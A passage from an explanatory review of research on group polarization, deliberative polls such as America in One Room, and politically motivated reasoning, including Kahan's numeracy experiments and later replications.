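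The next year, Vinokur and Burnstein tested a case in which the theories make opposite predictions. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, 455 students joined groups split into two camps of similar size on opposite sides. The camps should move further apart if people compare themselves with their own camp, but closer together if people respond to new reasons, since each camp hears reasons it did not know. The gap narrowed greatly, though the groups also showed a comparatively small amount of ordinary polarization.

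Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of earlier experiments concluded that both processes contribute and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. The two can also work together, because a new argument gives someone who wants to keep up with the group a respectable reason to shift their view.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Most of these experiments used students, but for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 citizens in Colorado. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Every group discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming. Afterwards, the liberals had moved further left on all three issues and the conservatives further right.

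Members of each group also came to agree more with one another. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even members' anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike, which makes it unlikely that people were just going along with the group in public.

The experiment was small, with sixty-three people in about ten groups of six, though its result agrees with many others. It compared the same people before and after a discussion in which they both listened and talked, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hearing like-minded neighbours and how much from stating and defending their own views.

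### Becoming more extreme without new reasons

Brauer and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They put 140 students at the University of Colorado into 35 groups of four whose members agreed on five political issues, such as a national health care system or cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs for 15 exchanges, in which each spoke for 30 seconds about an assigned issue while the other listened without replying. A fixed schedule kept how often a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

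Afterwards, students rated their attitudes on a 29-point scale, and the researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, which could range from 0 to 14. After adjusting for starting attitudes, extremity averaged 5.81 on the issues students had talked about and 4.84 on the others. Each time a student stated a view, it became about 0.09 points more extreme. Hearing about an issue more often made no reliable difference. Each additional person a student heard from added about 0.21 points, but this effect fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

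Students spoke about each issue 2.6 times on average, so speaking accounts for roughly 0.23 of the 0.97-point difference, or about a quarter. This suggests that polarization doesn't only reflect new information, because people learn nothing new about health care by stating their opinion of it again.

Brauer and colleagues then transcribed the exchanges of 16 groups, about half of them those where speaking had made views much more extreme and the rest those where it had done so least. Members repeated one another's arguments more often in groups where speaking had a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.62, or 0.54 after taking argument quality into account). Choosing groups from the two ends of the range probably inflates these figures.

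A further experiment tested the effect of repetition directly, with 44 groups of three who talked more freely for 16 minutes. In half of the groups, one member had secret instructions to reuse the others' arguments ("As Jennifer pointed out earlier"). In the other half, all members had instructions not to repeat each other. Frequent speaking made views more extreme, and this effect was stronger in the groups with a repeater. But overall, those groups did not polarize reliably more than the others. Repetition seems to strengthen the effect of speaking without being a large cause of polarization itself. People also found it hard to avoid repetition. In a sample of five groups with instructions not to repeat one another's arguments, members still did so six times per discussion on average.

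Other experiments involved no group. In studies the psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed in 1978, people who spent longer thinking about something came to evaluate it more extremely, without receiving any new information about it. Downing, Judd and Brauer found in 1992 that the more often people stated their attitude to a political issue, the more extreme it became. Tesser's explanation is that people gradually pay more attention to features that fit their overall opinion and less to features that don't. A person who likes the driving charge, for example, will think more about cleaner air and quieter streets and less about low-paid drivers. Brauer and colleagues extend this explanation to repeated statements.

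### Do thinking alone and like-minded discussion fail for the same reason?

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and Landemore attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find reasons mainly for one's own side, which the argumentative theory of reasoning predicts. The bias does little harm when an opponent supplies the missing reasons and attacks the weak ones. Someone thinking alone has no opponent, and neither does a like-minded group, whose members only add slightly different reasons for the conclusion they share. In both cases, people therefore become more extreme in their views and overconfident.

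This account fits the experiments on thinking alone better than an explanation based on social pressure, since someone thinking alone has nobody to impress. If it is right, the harm should also shrink when people look for reasons on the other side, and Mercier and Landemore cite several studies in which it did. They cite a Danish study by Hansen in which participants learned more facts supporting their own position when they discussed an issue with family and friends, and more facts supporting the other side at an organised event with people who disagreed.

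The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer have a more favourable view of private reflection. In January 2000 a citizens' jury in Australia considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a rainforest near a coral reef. The jurors visited the site and heard witnesses and background briefings before they began formal deliberation. Most changes of opinion happened in this earlier phase. The only belief that changed to a similar degree during formal deliberation was the fear that any decision about the road would leave the juror worse off. Three quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason for their change of mind. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of the change in opinion comes from private reflection, which they call "deliberation within". That would be good news for democracies with too many citizens to gather in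 one room.

Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, reply that jurors were far from alone in the early phase. They talked over lunch and tea, questioned witnesses and decided together what to ask them. They also knew they would soon have to discuss the matter formally, which may have made them think harder. Nobody recorded their conversations, so the study can't show how much of the change came from private thought.

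There is a simpler reason why this case does not conflict with Tesser's findings. Tesser's participants had only their own thoughts to work with, while the jurors got new reasons from the visit and the witnesses. Some people who worried about the reef learned that the road threatened it less than they had thought. The number of people in the room may therefore matter less than whether they hear reasons against their present views. They can hear such reasons from opponents, but a good witness or briefing may also provide them.

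Landemore and Mercier answer the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in a similar way. Sunstein has called group polarization a "law" and argued that it may be better to take the median of people's opinions before they talk. Landemore and Mercier reply that the law covers only discussions in which people do not weigh reasons for and against. They do not count these as deliberation, which they say requires members to examine and answer one another's arguments from at least two points of view. Sunstein had anticipated this objection, noting that even people who broadly agree have different perspectives and will exchange views of some kind.

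The definition makes the claim hard to refute. If a group counts as deliberating only when it properly considers both sides, defenders of the claim can always say that a group that polarized had not really deliberated. To test the claim, researchers who don't yet know how opinions moved would have to judge from the transcripts whether members answered each other's arguments.

### Is a more extreme view a worse one?

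A group can become more extreme without making a mistake. Suppose five people want to know whether a driving charge reduced traffic in another city, and they start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Each then reads a different, independent study that makes "yes" twice as likely as "no", so each should be 67% confident in "yes". If they share what they have read, the odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, and everyone should move from 67% to 97% confident.

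Now suppose that all five have read the same study. The odds are still 2 to 1, so the discussion should leave them at 67%. If they treat one another's agreement as new evidence, they will reach 97% from one study. Both groups hold the same opinions before and after discussion, so someone who sees only those opinions can't tell the groups apart. Polarization reflects an error only if people counted the same reasons more than once or pooled a skewed selection of reasons.

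The experiment with paired exchanges showed signs of both good and bad reasoning. Hearing from another person changed students' views more than hearing the same person again, which is sensible because another person may have independent reasons. Even without arguments, other people's answers can be evidence if they reached them independently. But becoming more extreme by restating one's own view means counting the same reasons twice.

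The topic of a discussion, as well as the people in it, can skew which reasons come up. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Juries systematically awarded more than the median amount their members had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage in discussion. The increase alone doesn't show whether the juries improved on their members' first judgments. They did if the arguments for higher awards really are better. If those arguments are only easier to make, perhaps because nobody wants to sound mean towards an injured person, the awards are too high.

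Where accuracy can be checked, groups that start out in agreement sometimes do worse than individuals. In Palmer and Loveland's 2008 study of employee performance reviews, cited by Gould and Walker, groups that largely agreed before discussion gave less accurate ratings afterwards than individuals did.

When the two groups in the Colorado experiment moved further apart on a question of fact, at least one of them must have moved away from the truth. This applies to the factual parts of the debate about global warming, and perhaps to what affirmative action achieves. It doesn't apply to whether same-sex couples should be able to form civil unions, insofar as that is a question of values. Even on the factual questions, both groups may have reasoned well from the reasons they had, but each lacked reasons that people in the other city could have supplied.

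Mercier and Sperber point out that like-minded groups can also reason well about matters on which their members disagree. Residents who all oppose the driving charge may disagree about whether to petition the council or go to court. Someone who prefers the petition has good reason to look for flaws in the legal case, and the others have good reason to answer. The same discussion could therefore produce both a sounder plan and a more one-sided view of the charge. Mercier and Landemore suggest taking a quick poll before a discussion. If everyone already agrees, the group can skip the discussion or appoint someone to argue the other side.

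## Does discussion work better when the group is mixed?

If like-minded groups go wrong because nobody in them gives the opposing reasons, putting people who disagree together should help. Several large experiments have done this, and the participants mostly did not become more extreme. But nearly all of them also gave people a balanced briefing, a moderator and rules for the discussion, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the mixing.

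### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known format, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. It is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which people with opposing views have checked for balance.

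Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups, so each group should have roughly the same spread of opinions as the whole sample. A moderator tries to bring up the arguments on both sides and keeps their own opinion private. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again.

Groups do not vote or try to reach agreement, and the final survey is confidential. This should weaken the majority's influence, which is strong when a group has to settle on one answer.

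Where possible, organisers also survey a control group, whose members answer the same questions twice but get no briefing or discussion. The comparison matters because people change their answers between surveys anyway. Someone who carelessly gave a proposal 10 out of 10 will probably give it a lower score next time, and that would look like moderation.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844. Participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

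Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the strongest answer, at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members leaned toward their own party's end. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. The parties converged reliably more than in the control group on 20, counting one proposal on which they ended up on the same side.

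| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
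| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

In every row, both parties moved in the same direction, and in the first four the gap narrowed because one party moved further. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees and came to oppose it more firmly, as a polarizing group would. Two parties can therefore grow closer while one of them becomes more extreme.

Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the gap between the parties narrowed on all 26 proposals, and on each one it narrowed reliably more for those who deliberated than for the control group. Some narrowing was inevitable in both groups, since a person at 10 can only stay there or move down.

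Participants also came to like the other party more. On a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects of the weekend faded, but differences in voting intention were still large more than a year later. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models influence their users' views, deliberative polls bring the parties together on complex policy matters rather than on symbolic issues tied to identity.

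The experiment compared attending the whole weekend with staying at home, so it can't show whether a group of 13 Republicans with the same briefing, moderator and experts would have moved as far as Republicans did in mixed groups. Fishkin and colleagues argue that information alone wouldn't have been enough, because people who received only information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all.

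### Did people give in to the group?

A pooled analysis of 21 deliberative polls, 16 of them in Britain or the United States, tested for signs of social pressure. It covered 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, drawn from 372 small groups and 139 issues. If participants had mainly gone along with one another, each group's opinions should have become more alike, moved further in the direction the group already leaned, and drifted towards the views of members with more social advantages, such as men and people with more education or income.

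Discussion did not change groups' opinions in a consistent way. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) shrank by 0.013 on average. Groups moved further in the direction they already leaned in 45% of cases, and towards the views of their more advantaged members in 45% to 49%, depending on the kind of advantage. Individuals did change their answers, by 0.2 on average.

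These results count strongly against the idea that discussion inevitably polarizes groups. They are weaker evidence that people weighed the reasons well, because random changes of mind would also move about as many groups in one direction as in the other.

### Opinions that converge and people who change places

Polarization scores reflect how widely opinions are spread, so they cannot show whether the same people still hold the extreme views. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues measured this separately in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), using three events on Stanford University's online deliberation platform. The platform hosted dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Software replaces the human moderator, queuing speakers and giving each up to 45 seconds.

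Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 before a discussion and 3, 4, 6 and 7 after it. Their opinions have converged, but this could have happened in very different ways.

| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | After, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by 75% in both cases, but Kendall's τ, which measures whether people keep their order, differs. It is the number of pairs of people who kept their order minus the number who reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs. In the middle column all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the last column three keep it and three reverse it, so τ is 0. Goyal and colleagues call a fall in τ "opinion mixing".

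Two of the events were Community Forums that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2022 forum, 6,342 people in 32 countries answered questions about bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, and in the 2023 forum, 1,529 people answered questions about generative AI. Both forums had large control groups.

Opinions mixed more among people who deliberated, as indicated by a lower τ. In 2022, their median τ was 0.248, compared with 0.296 in the control group, and their τ was lower on 69 of the 71 questions. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and τ was lower on 41 of 44 questions.

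The difference is consistent but small. The share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2, which in 2022 comes to about 62% with deliberation and 65% without it. Pairs therefore changed order almost as often among people who only answered the survey twice, which suggests that many had no settled view about how to police virtual spaces. Goyal and colleagues take the additional reordering with deliberation as a sign of "genuine reconsideration". It may be, but τ would also fall if people answered less carefully the second time.

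Without a control group, researchers would have seen opinions converge after deliberation in both 2022 and 2023, and credited the discussions with all of it. But in 2022 the control group converged more. The median question's variance fell by 6.8% in that group and by 4.0% among people who deliberated. Opinions spread further apart on 28 of the 71 questions after deliberation, but on only two in the control group. In 2023 the people who deliberated converged more, with variance falling by 9.3%, compared with 5.8% in the control group.

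A 2023 review by Caluwaerts and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, also found mixed results. Of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, about half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease.

### Which discussions went with changes of opinion?

The third event, Shaping Our Future, took place in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. Its 617 participants met in 116 groups to discuss eight proposals on political reform, climate and the economy. Goyal and colleagues could match the transcripts to the survey answers, so they had a language model rate each of 6,232 statements on whether it supported the proposal, how well it justified its point, and whether it added anything new.

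The more supportive a group's statements were, the more its members' opinions moved in favour of the proposal. Each additional point of support, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), went with a rise of 1.6 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, while novelty made no reliable difference.

This result gives only limited support to the view that reasons change minds, because the measure of justification was narrow. The model rated whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A vivid story about one person's rent would score well, even if it were a poor guide to the effects of a minimum wage. Statements with examples or anecdotes were associated with larger changes, but the results don't show whether sounder arguments were too.

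Shaping Our Future had no control group, so nobody can tell how much participants' opinions would have changed if they had only answered the survey twice. For the same reason, Goyal and colleagues could not use the event to measure how much mixing the discussion caused.

Even with a control group, the statements might have reflected changes of opinion rather than caused them, because people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing may have spoken more favourably in the discussion. To check, Goyal and colleagues looked only at people who had said nothing about a given proposal, on average 28% of the group. Their opinions also moved with the group's statements, by 1.19 points for each point of support. This makes it more likely that listening had an effect, but something else that a group's members shared could still explain both the statements and the shifts in opinion.

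### Is it the mixing or the rules?

A 2012 experiment in Finland varied who was in each discussion group but kept the briefing, moderators and rules the same. It scored attitudes to immigration from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable views, and left out people near the middle. The 207 participants joined either mixed groups, with four supporters and four opponents of immigration, or groups entirely on one side. A control group of 369 people only filled in surveys.

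Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it by 1.8 points in mixed groups and by 0.67 in like-minded groups. The increase in like-minded groups is surprising, since these opponents should have become more hostile. But opponents in the control group became more favourable by 0.49 without any discussion, so talking to other opponents probably made little difference. Supporters kept their views in mixed groups and became slightly more favourable in like-minded ones, while supporters in the control group became less favourable by 0.51.

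Group composition therefore seems to have mattered, at least for the opponents. By the end of the day, 14 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups had crossed to the favourable side, compared with six of the 42 in like-minded groups. Three weeks later, the number in like-minded groups had risen to 11. Chance may have exaggerated the contrast, because the opponents in mixed groups had started out more hostile and so had further to move. Some of the most hostile opponents also did not attend.

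*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment in which people who felt the same way about a linguistic minority talked in groups, some with rules for deliberation and some without. Only the groups without rules polarized. Good rules may therefore be enough to stop a like-minded group from becoming more extreme. The Finnish immigration results suggest that including people who disagree does more than this, because it sometimes changes people's minds.

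A change of mind in either direction may or may not be an improvement. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, dispute the common view that moderation is a good outcome of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, they found that people who became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or emotions from those who became more moderate.

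### Less polarized, better informed or more accurate?

Less polarization, more knowledge and more accurate answers are separate outcomes of deliberation, though reports often treat them as one benefit. A discussion about a charge for driving could bring two camps together around a wrong traffic forecast, or it could teach everyone how the charge works and leave them as divided as before.

In the Finnish immigration experiment, mixed and like-minded groups improved about equally on a quiz about immigration, although their opinions changed by different amounts. The average share of correct answers rose from 43% to 63%. The gains came on questions that the briefing had answered, so they show that people remembered the briefing. They provide little evidence about whether the discussion helped anyone work out something the briefing had not told them.

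Most deliberative polls cannot measure accuracy at all, because they ask about policy proposals, which have no answer key.

In a 2019 experiment, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked 1,120 Democrats and Republicans questions with known answers. Each question concerned a fact on which the parties tend to differ, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. People gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of others in their own party, and could revise their answer twice (design described in Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*).

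These groups were like-minded, but individual beliefs still became 35% more accurate, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's estimates.

According to Chuang and colleagues, the improvement happens because people whose first estimates are more accurate tend to revise them less, and so pull the average towards the truth. The surest person had the same effect in the Neptune example when their guess was close.

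This result doesn't contradict the experiments in which like-minded discussion made views more extreme. The participants here saw numbers and heard no arguments, so they could not pool one-sided reasons. Becker also pointed out that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group wanting to stir up controversy might behave differently.

Even when people exchange only numbers, their estimates don't always improve. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how the initial estimates are distributed and how concentrated influence is in a few members of the network.

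In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors wrote higher-quality articles than uniform or moderate teams. However, editors choose which articles to work on, so the teams may have differed in other ways, and article quality covers more than whether the claims are true.

### Can the organisers steer the result?

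The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the proposals, approve the briefing, invite the experts and train the moderators. A critic can object that participants end up closer to the organisers' views than to the views they would have formed with better information. Results on immigration give this objection some support. In the Finnish experiment, every reliable change among people who deliberated was towards a more favourable view of immigration. At America in One Room, Republicans moved a long way in the same direction on all five polarized immigration proposals.

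Fishkin and colleagues reply that the format has safeguards. At America in One Room, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the briefing, and groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, and the figure was similar in both parties. Opinions also moved to the right on some economic questions, as Democrats became more doubtful about the cost of savings bonds for newborns and about a single national minimum wage.

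These answers deal well with a moderator who openly takes sides, but less well with omissions, because participants can't notice that an argument is missing if nobody has told them about it. The Finnish organisers, for example, left statistics on crime and unemployment out of their briefing because the topics were politically controversial. This kept the tone neutral but omitted evidence that opponents of immigration might have considered important.

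The organisers of that experiment also considered whether people had given the answers they thought respectable, being among strangers on a university campus. They pointed out that the surveys were anonymous and that opponents in like-minded groups kept becoming more favourable in the three weeks after they went home. The briefing probably wasn't the main cause of the change either, because opponents whose quiz answers showed no new knowledge moved about as much as those who had learned something.

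A direct test would give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved by people on both sides, and compare the groups' opinions after discussion. If those opinions differed, the result of a deliberative poll would depend partly on which fair-looking briefing the organisers chose.

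## Does political identity stop people from weighing arguments fairly?

People in a mixed group hear reasons they would not have thought of, but this helps only if they weigh those reasons fairly. Someone whose friends all oppose the driving charge might dismiss a good study in its favour because they dislike the conclusion. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes what it supports. Many experiments seem to show it, but it is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

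### When do two people disagree fairly?

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, separates what a person believed beforehand from the weight of the new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 mean that someone thinks a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, which is 80% confidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. People can start from different odds without being biased. Their reasoning is motivated if the likelihood ratio they use depends on whether they want the claim to be true.

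In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it read the same two studies, one supporting each side. Each group thought better of the study that agreed with it. Bias could explain this result, but honest people can also disagree in this way.

Suppose Eva is 80% sure that driving charges cut traffic, and Omar is only 20% sure. They agree that half of all traffic studies are sound and always reach the right answer, and that the other half are no better than a coin toss. A new study reports that charges cut traffic. For Eva, the chance that the study is sound is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 62%. For Omar, it is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 29%. Eva thinks the study is probably sound and Omar thinks it is probably worthless, but neither is being unfair, because it is reasonable to doubt a study more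 when its result seems unlikely.

Eva and Omar nevertheless give the study the same weight. A study had a 75% chance of finding that charges work if they do, and a 25% chance if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for both. Eva's confidence rises from 80% to 92% and Omar's from 20% to 43%. Their different ratings of the study therefore don't show whether either of them is biased.

Omar would be biased if he gave this study less weight than an equally good one supporting his own side. The table shows his confidence that charges cut traffic after he reads several independent studies that all support this.

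| How Omar treats an unwelcome study | Likelihood ratio he uses | After one study | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 3 | 43% | 69% | 95% |
| Discounts it | 1.5 | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Ignores it | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Takes it as evidence for the opposite | 0.5 | 11% | 6% | 2% |

The evidence backfires only in the bottom row. If Omar discounts unwelcome studies, he still comes to believe that charges work, but after four studies instead of two. Discounting does more harm when the evidence is mixed. After one study on each side, a fair reader would be back at 20%. If Omar gives the welcome study its full weight and the unwelcome one a ratio of 1.5, he ends up at 11%, more certain than before even though the evidence was balanced.

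### Why protecting a group's belief might make sense

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has proposed that people reason this way about politics to protect their standing in a group defined by shared beliefs. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this kind of motivated reasoning identity-protective cognition. An ordinary voter who is wrong about climate change does no measurable harm to the climate or to anyone else, but in some communities a person who takes the "wrong" side may lose friends, trust and even work. It can therefore make sense for each person to read the evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their friends. If everyone does so, the country will be slow to agree on facts that matter to everyone. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the overgrazing of common land.

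They expect political identity to have this effect only rarely, because a factual question must first become a sign of group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. Few people think of themselves mainly as liberals or conservatives. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan treats political outlook as a proxy for the social groups people actually belong to.

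The penalties fall on people who voice the wrong opinion, so a cautious person could agree aloud while privately believing what the evidence supports. Kahan therefore also has to claim that people come to believe what is safe to say, and so give the same answers in an anonymous survey.

Kahan and colleagues predict that people who are good with numbers will disagree more about politically charged data than other people do, because they have more skill to use in defending their side. A more familiar theory, that people disagree about science because they don't understand it well, predicts that they will disagree less.

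### The skin cream and the handgun ban

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person also read about a fictional study and said what it showed. In one version, researchers gave a new skin cream to some patients with a rash but not others, then counted how many in each group got better or worse.

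| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants did not see the last column, which shows that patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Two tempting shortcuts lead to the opposite conclusion. Comparing 223 with 75 ignores the patients who got better without the cream. Comparing 223 with 107 ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so in their table the cream helped.

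In the political version, the rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public from cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. Here too, half the tables had swapped headings, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban was linked to less crime, which liberals would welcome, and sometimes to more, which conservatives would welcome.

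Across all versions of the task, 59% of people chose the wrong one of two answers, which is worse than guessing. In the skin cream version, politics made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped a lot, though only people in the top tenth for numeracy reached 75% accuracy. In the handgun ban version, people in the top tenth were right 57% of the time.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans. Among people who answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those for whom the right answer was welcome were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those for whom it was unwelcome. Among people who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. Being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer was welcome. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that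 crime had risen, but only 3 points more likely to see that it had fallen. Highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that crime had fallen and 11 points more likely to see that it had risen, though the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people, like everyone else, started with a shortcut. They did the calculation and found the mistake only if they disliked the shortcut's answer. People were not just reciting their party's view, because then less numerate people would have done as well as numerate people when the right answer was one they liked.

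The central result depends on the 20-point difference between the gaps of 45 and 25 points. The margin of error on that difference is 16 points, so the data would also fit a difference of only 4.

### Does bias grow with skill?

The experiment attracted great interest because it implied that teaching people to reason better could divide them further. Later tests have mostly failed to replicate its result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent team that had found the same pattern (in Australians, on climate change), six papers that had not, and three with mixed results. They classed Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed. Persson's team, which had published its analysis plan in advance, tested 3,000 people and did not find that numeracy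 generally widened the political gap, according to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

Kahan objected that the early failed replications had used small samples of easily recruited volunteers, who might not resemble typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that it was suitable. In January 2022 they showed each person a table with the original study's numbers, presented as data about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

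People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the right answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points. On gun control, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and 2 points among those above it, though this difference could be due to chance.

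Other recent experiments also found, with some qualifications, that skill does not make bias worse. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that people judged fictitious climate studies in line with their attitudes. More numerate people judged the two sides' studies more evenly, but it remained unclear whether numeracy also changed how strongly they favoured their own side. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found that political content can make skilled people less accurate without making them more partisan. Their highly numerate participants solved 85% of the skin-cream problems and 75% of the political ones. Less numerate participants solved 40% and 46%, a difference well within chance.

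### Motive or prior belief?

Even the 9-point gap doesn't prove that anyone wanted to reach a particular conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often cannot show this. Researchers randomly show some people a result that suits their politics and others a result that doesn't. A welcome result is usually also the one people expected, so the two groups differ in both what they want to believe about the result and how much it surprises them. Someone who believes that handgun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that seems to show the opposite simply because it is surprising.

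One of Kahan and colleagues' own results shows how much expectations can matter. People with average political views were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban went with more crime than when it went with less. This difference is about as large as the political gap among the less numerate. The researchers had not predicted it, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail.

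Shared expectations can also affect answers when politics does not. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans differed little on any of them. On some tables, though, people did much better when the data pointed one way than when the same numbers pointed the other way.

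Gustafsson and colleagues reply that the distinction between prior belief and group loyalty matters less than it seems. The task asks what the numbers in a table show, so a person who answers from prior belief has made a mistake, whatever caused it. They add that people may have formed their prior beliefs through motivated choices, such as which newspaper to read. The cause still matters, because if prior beliefs alone can produce these mistakes, people should also make them on topics where group loyalty is not at stake.

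Political identity may stop people from weighing arguments fairly. Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 Americans what they believed about handgun bans or skin creams before showing them a table of data on the topic. Political outlook only weakly predicted beliefs about gun control (a correlation of 0.24). Greater numeracy did not widen the gap between left and right, but it did widen the gap between people whose prior belief matched the data and people whose belief didn't. The second gap also widened for skin creams, where no political group had a stake.

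That result is weaker than it sounds. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis, and about half of the answers were right overall, as expected from guessing. People were also no more accurate on average when the data fitted their prior beliefs. On handgun bans, they were right 50% of the time when the data fitted and 52% when it didn't. On the skin cream, they were right 37% of the time when it fitted and 61% when it didn't.

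Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for prior beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when a table matched their prior belief, and 8 points more likely when it matched their politics, down from 9.3 without the adjustment for prior beliefs. But a few survey answers only roughly measure what a person expects, so some of the remaining 8 points may reflect expectations that the survey missed.

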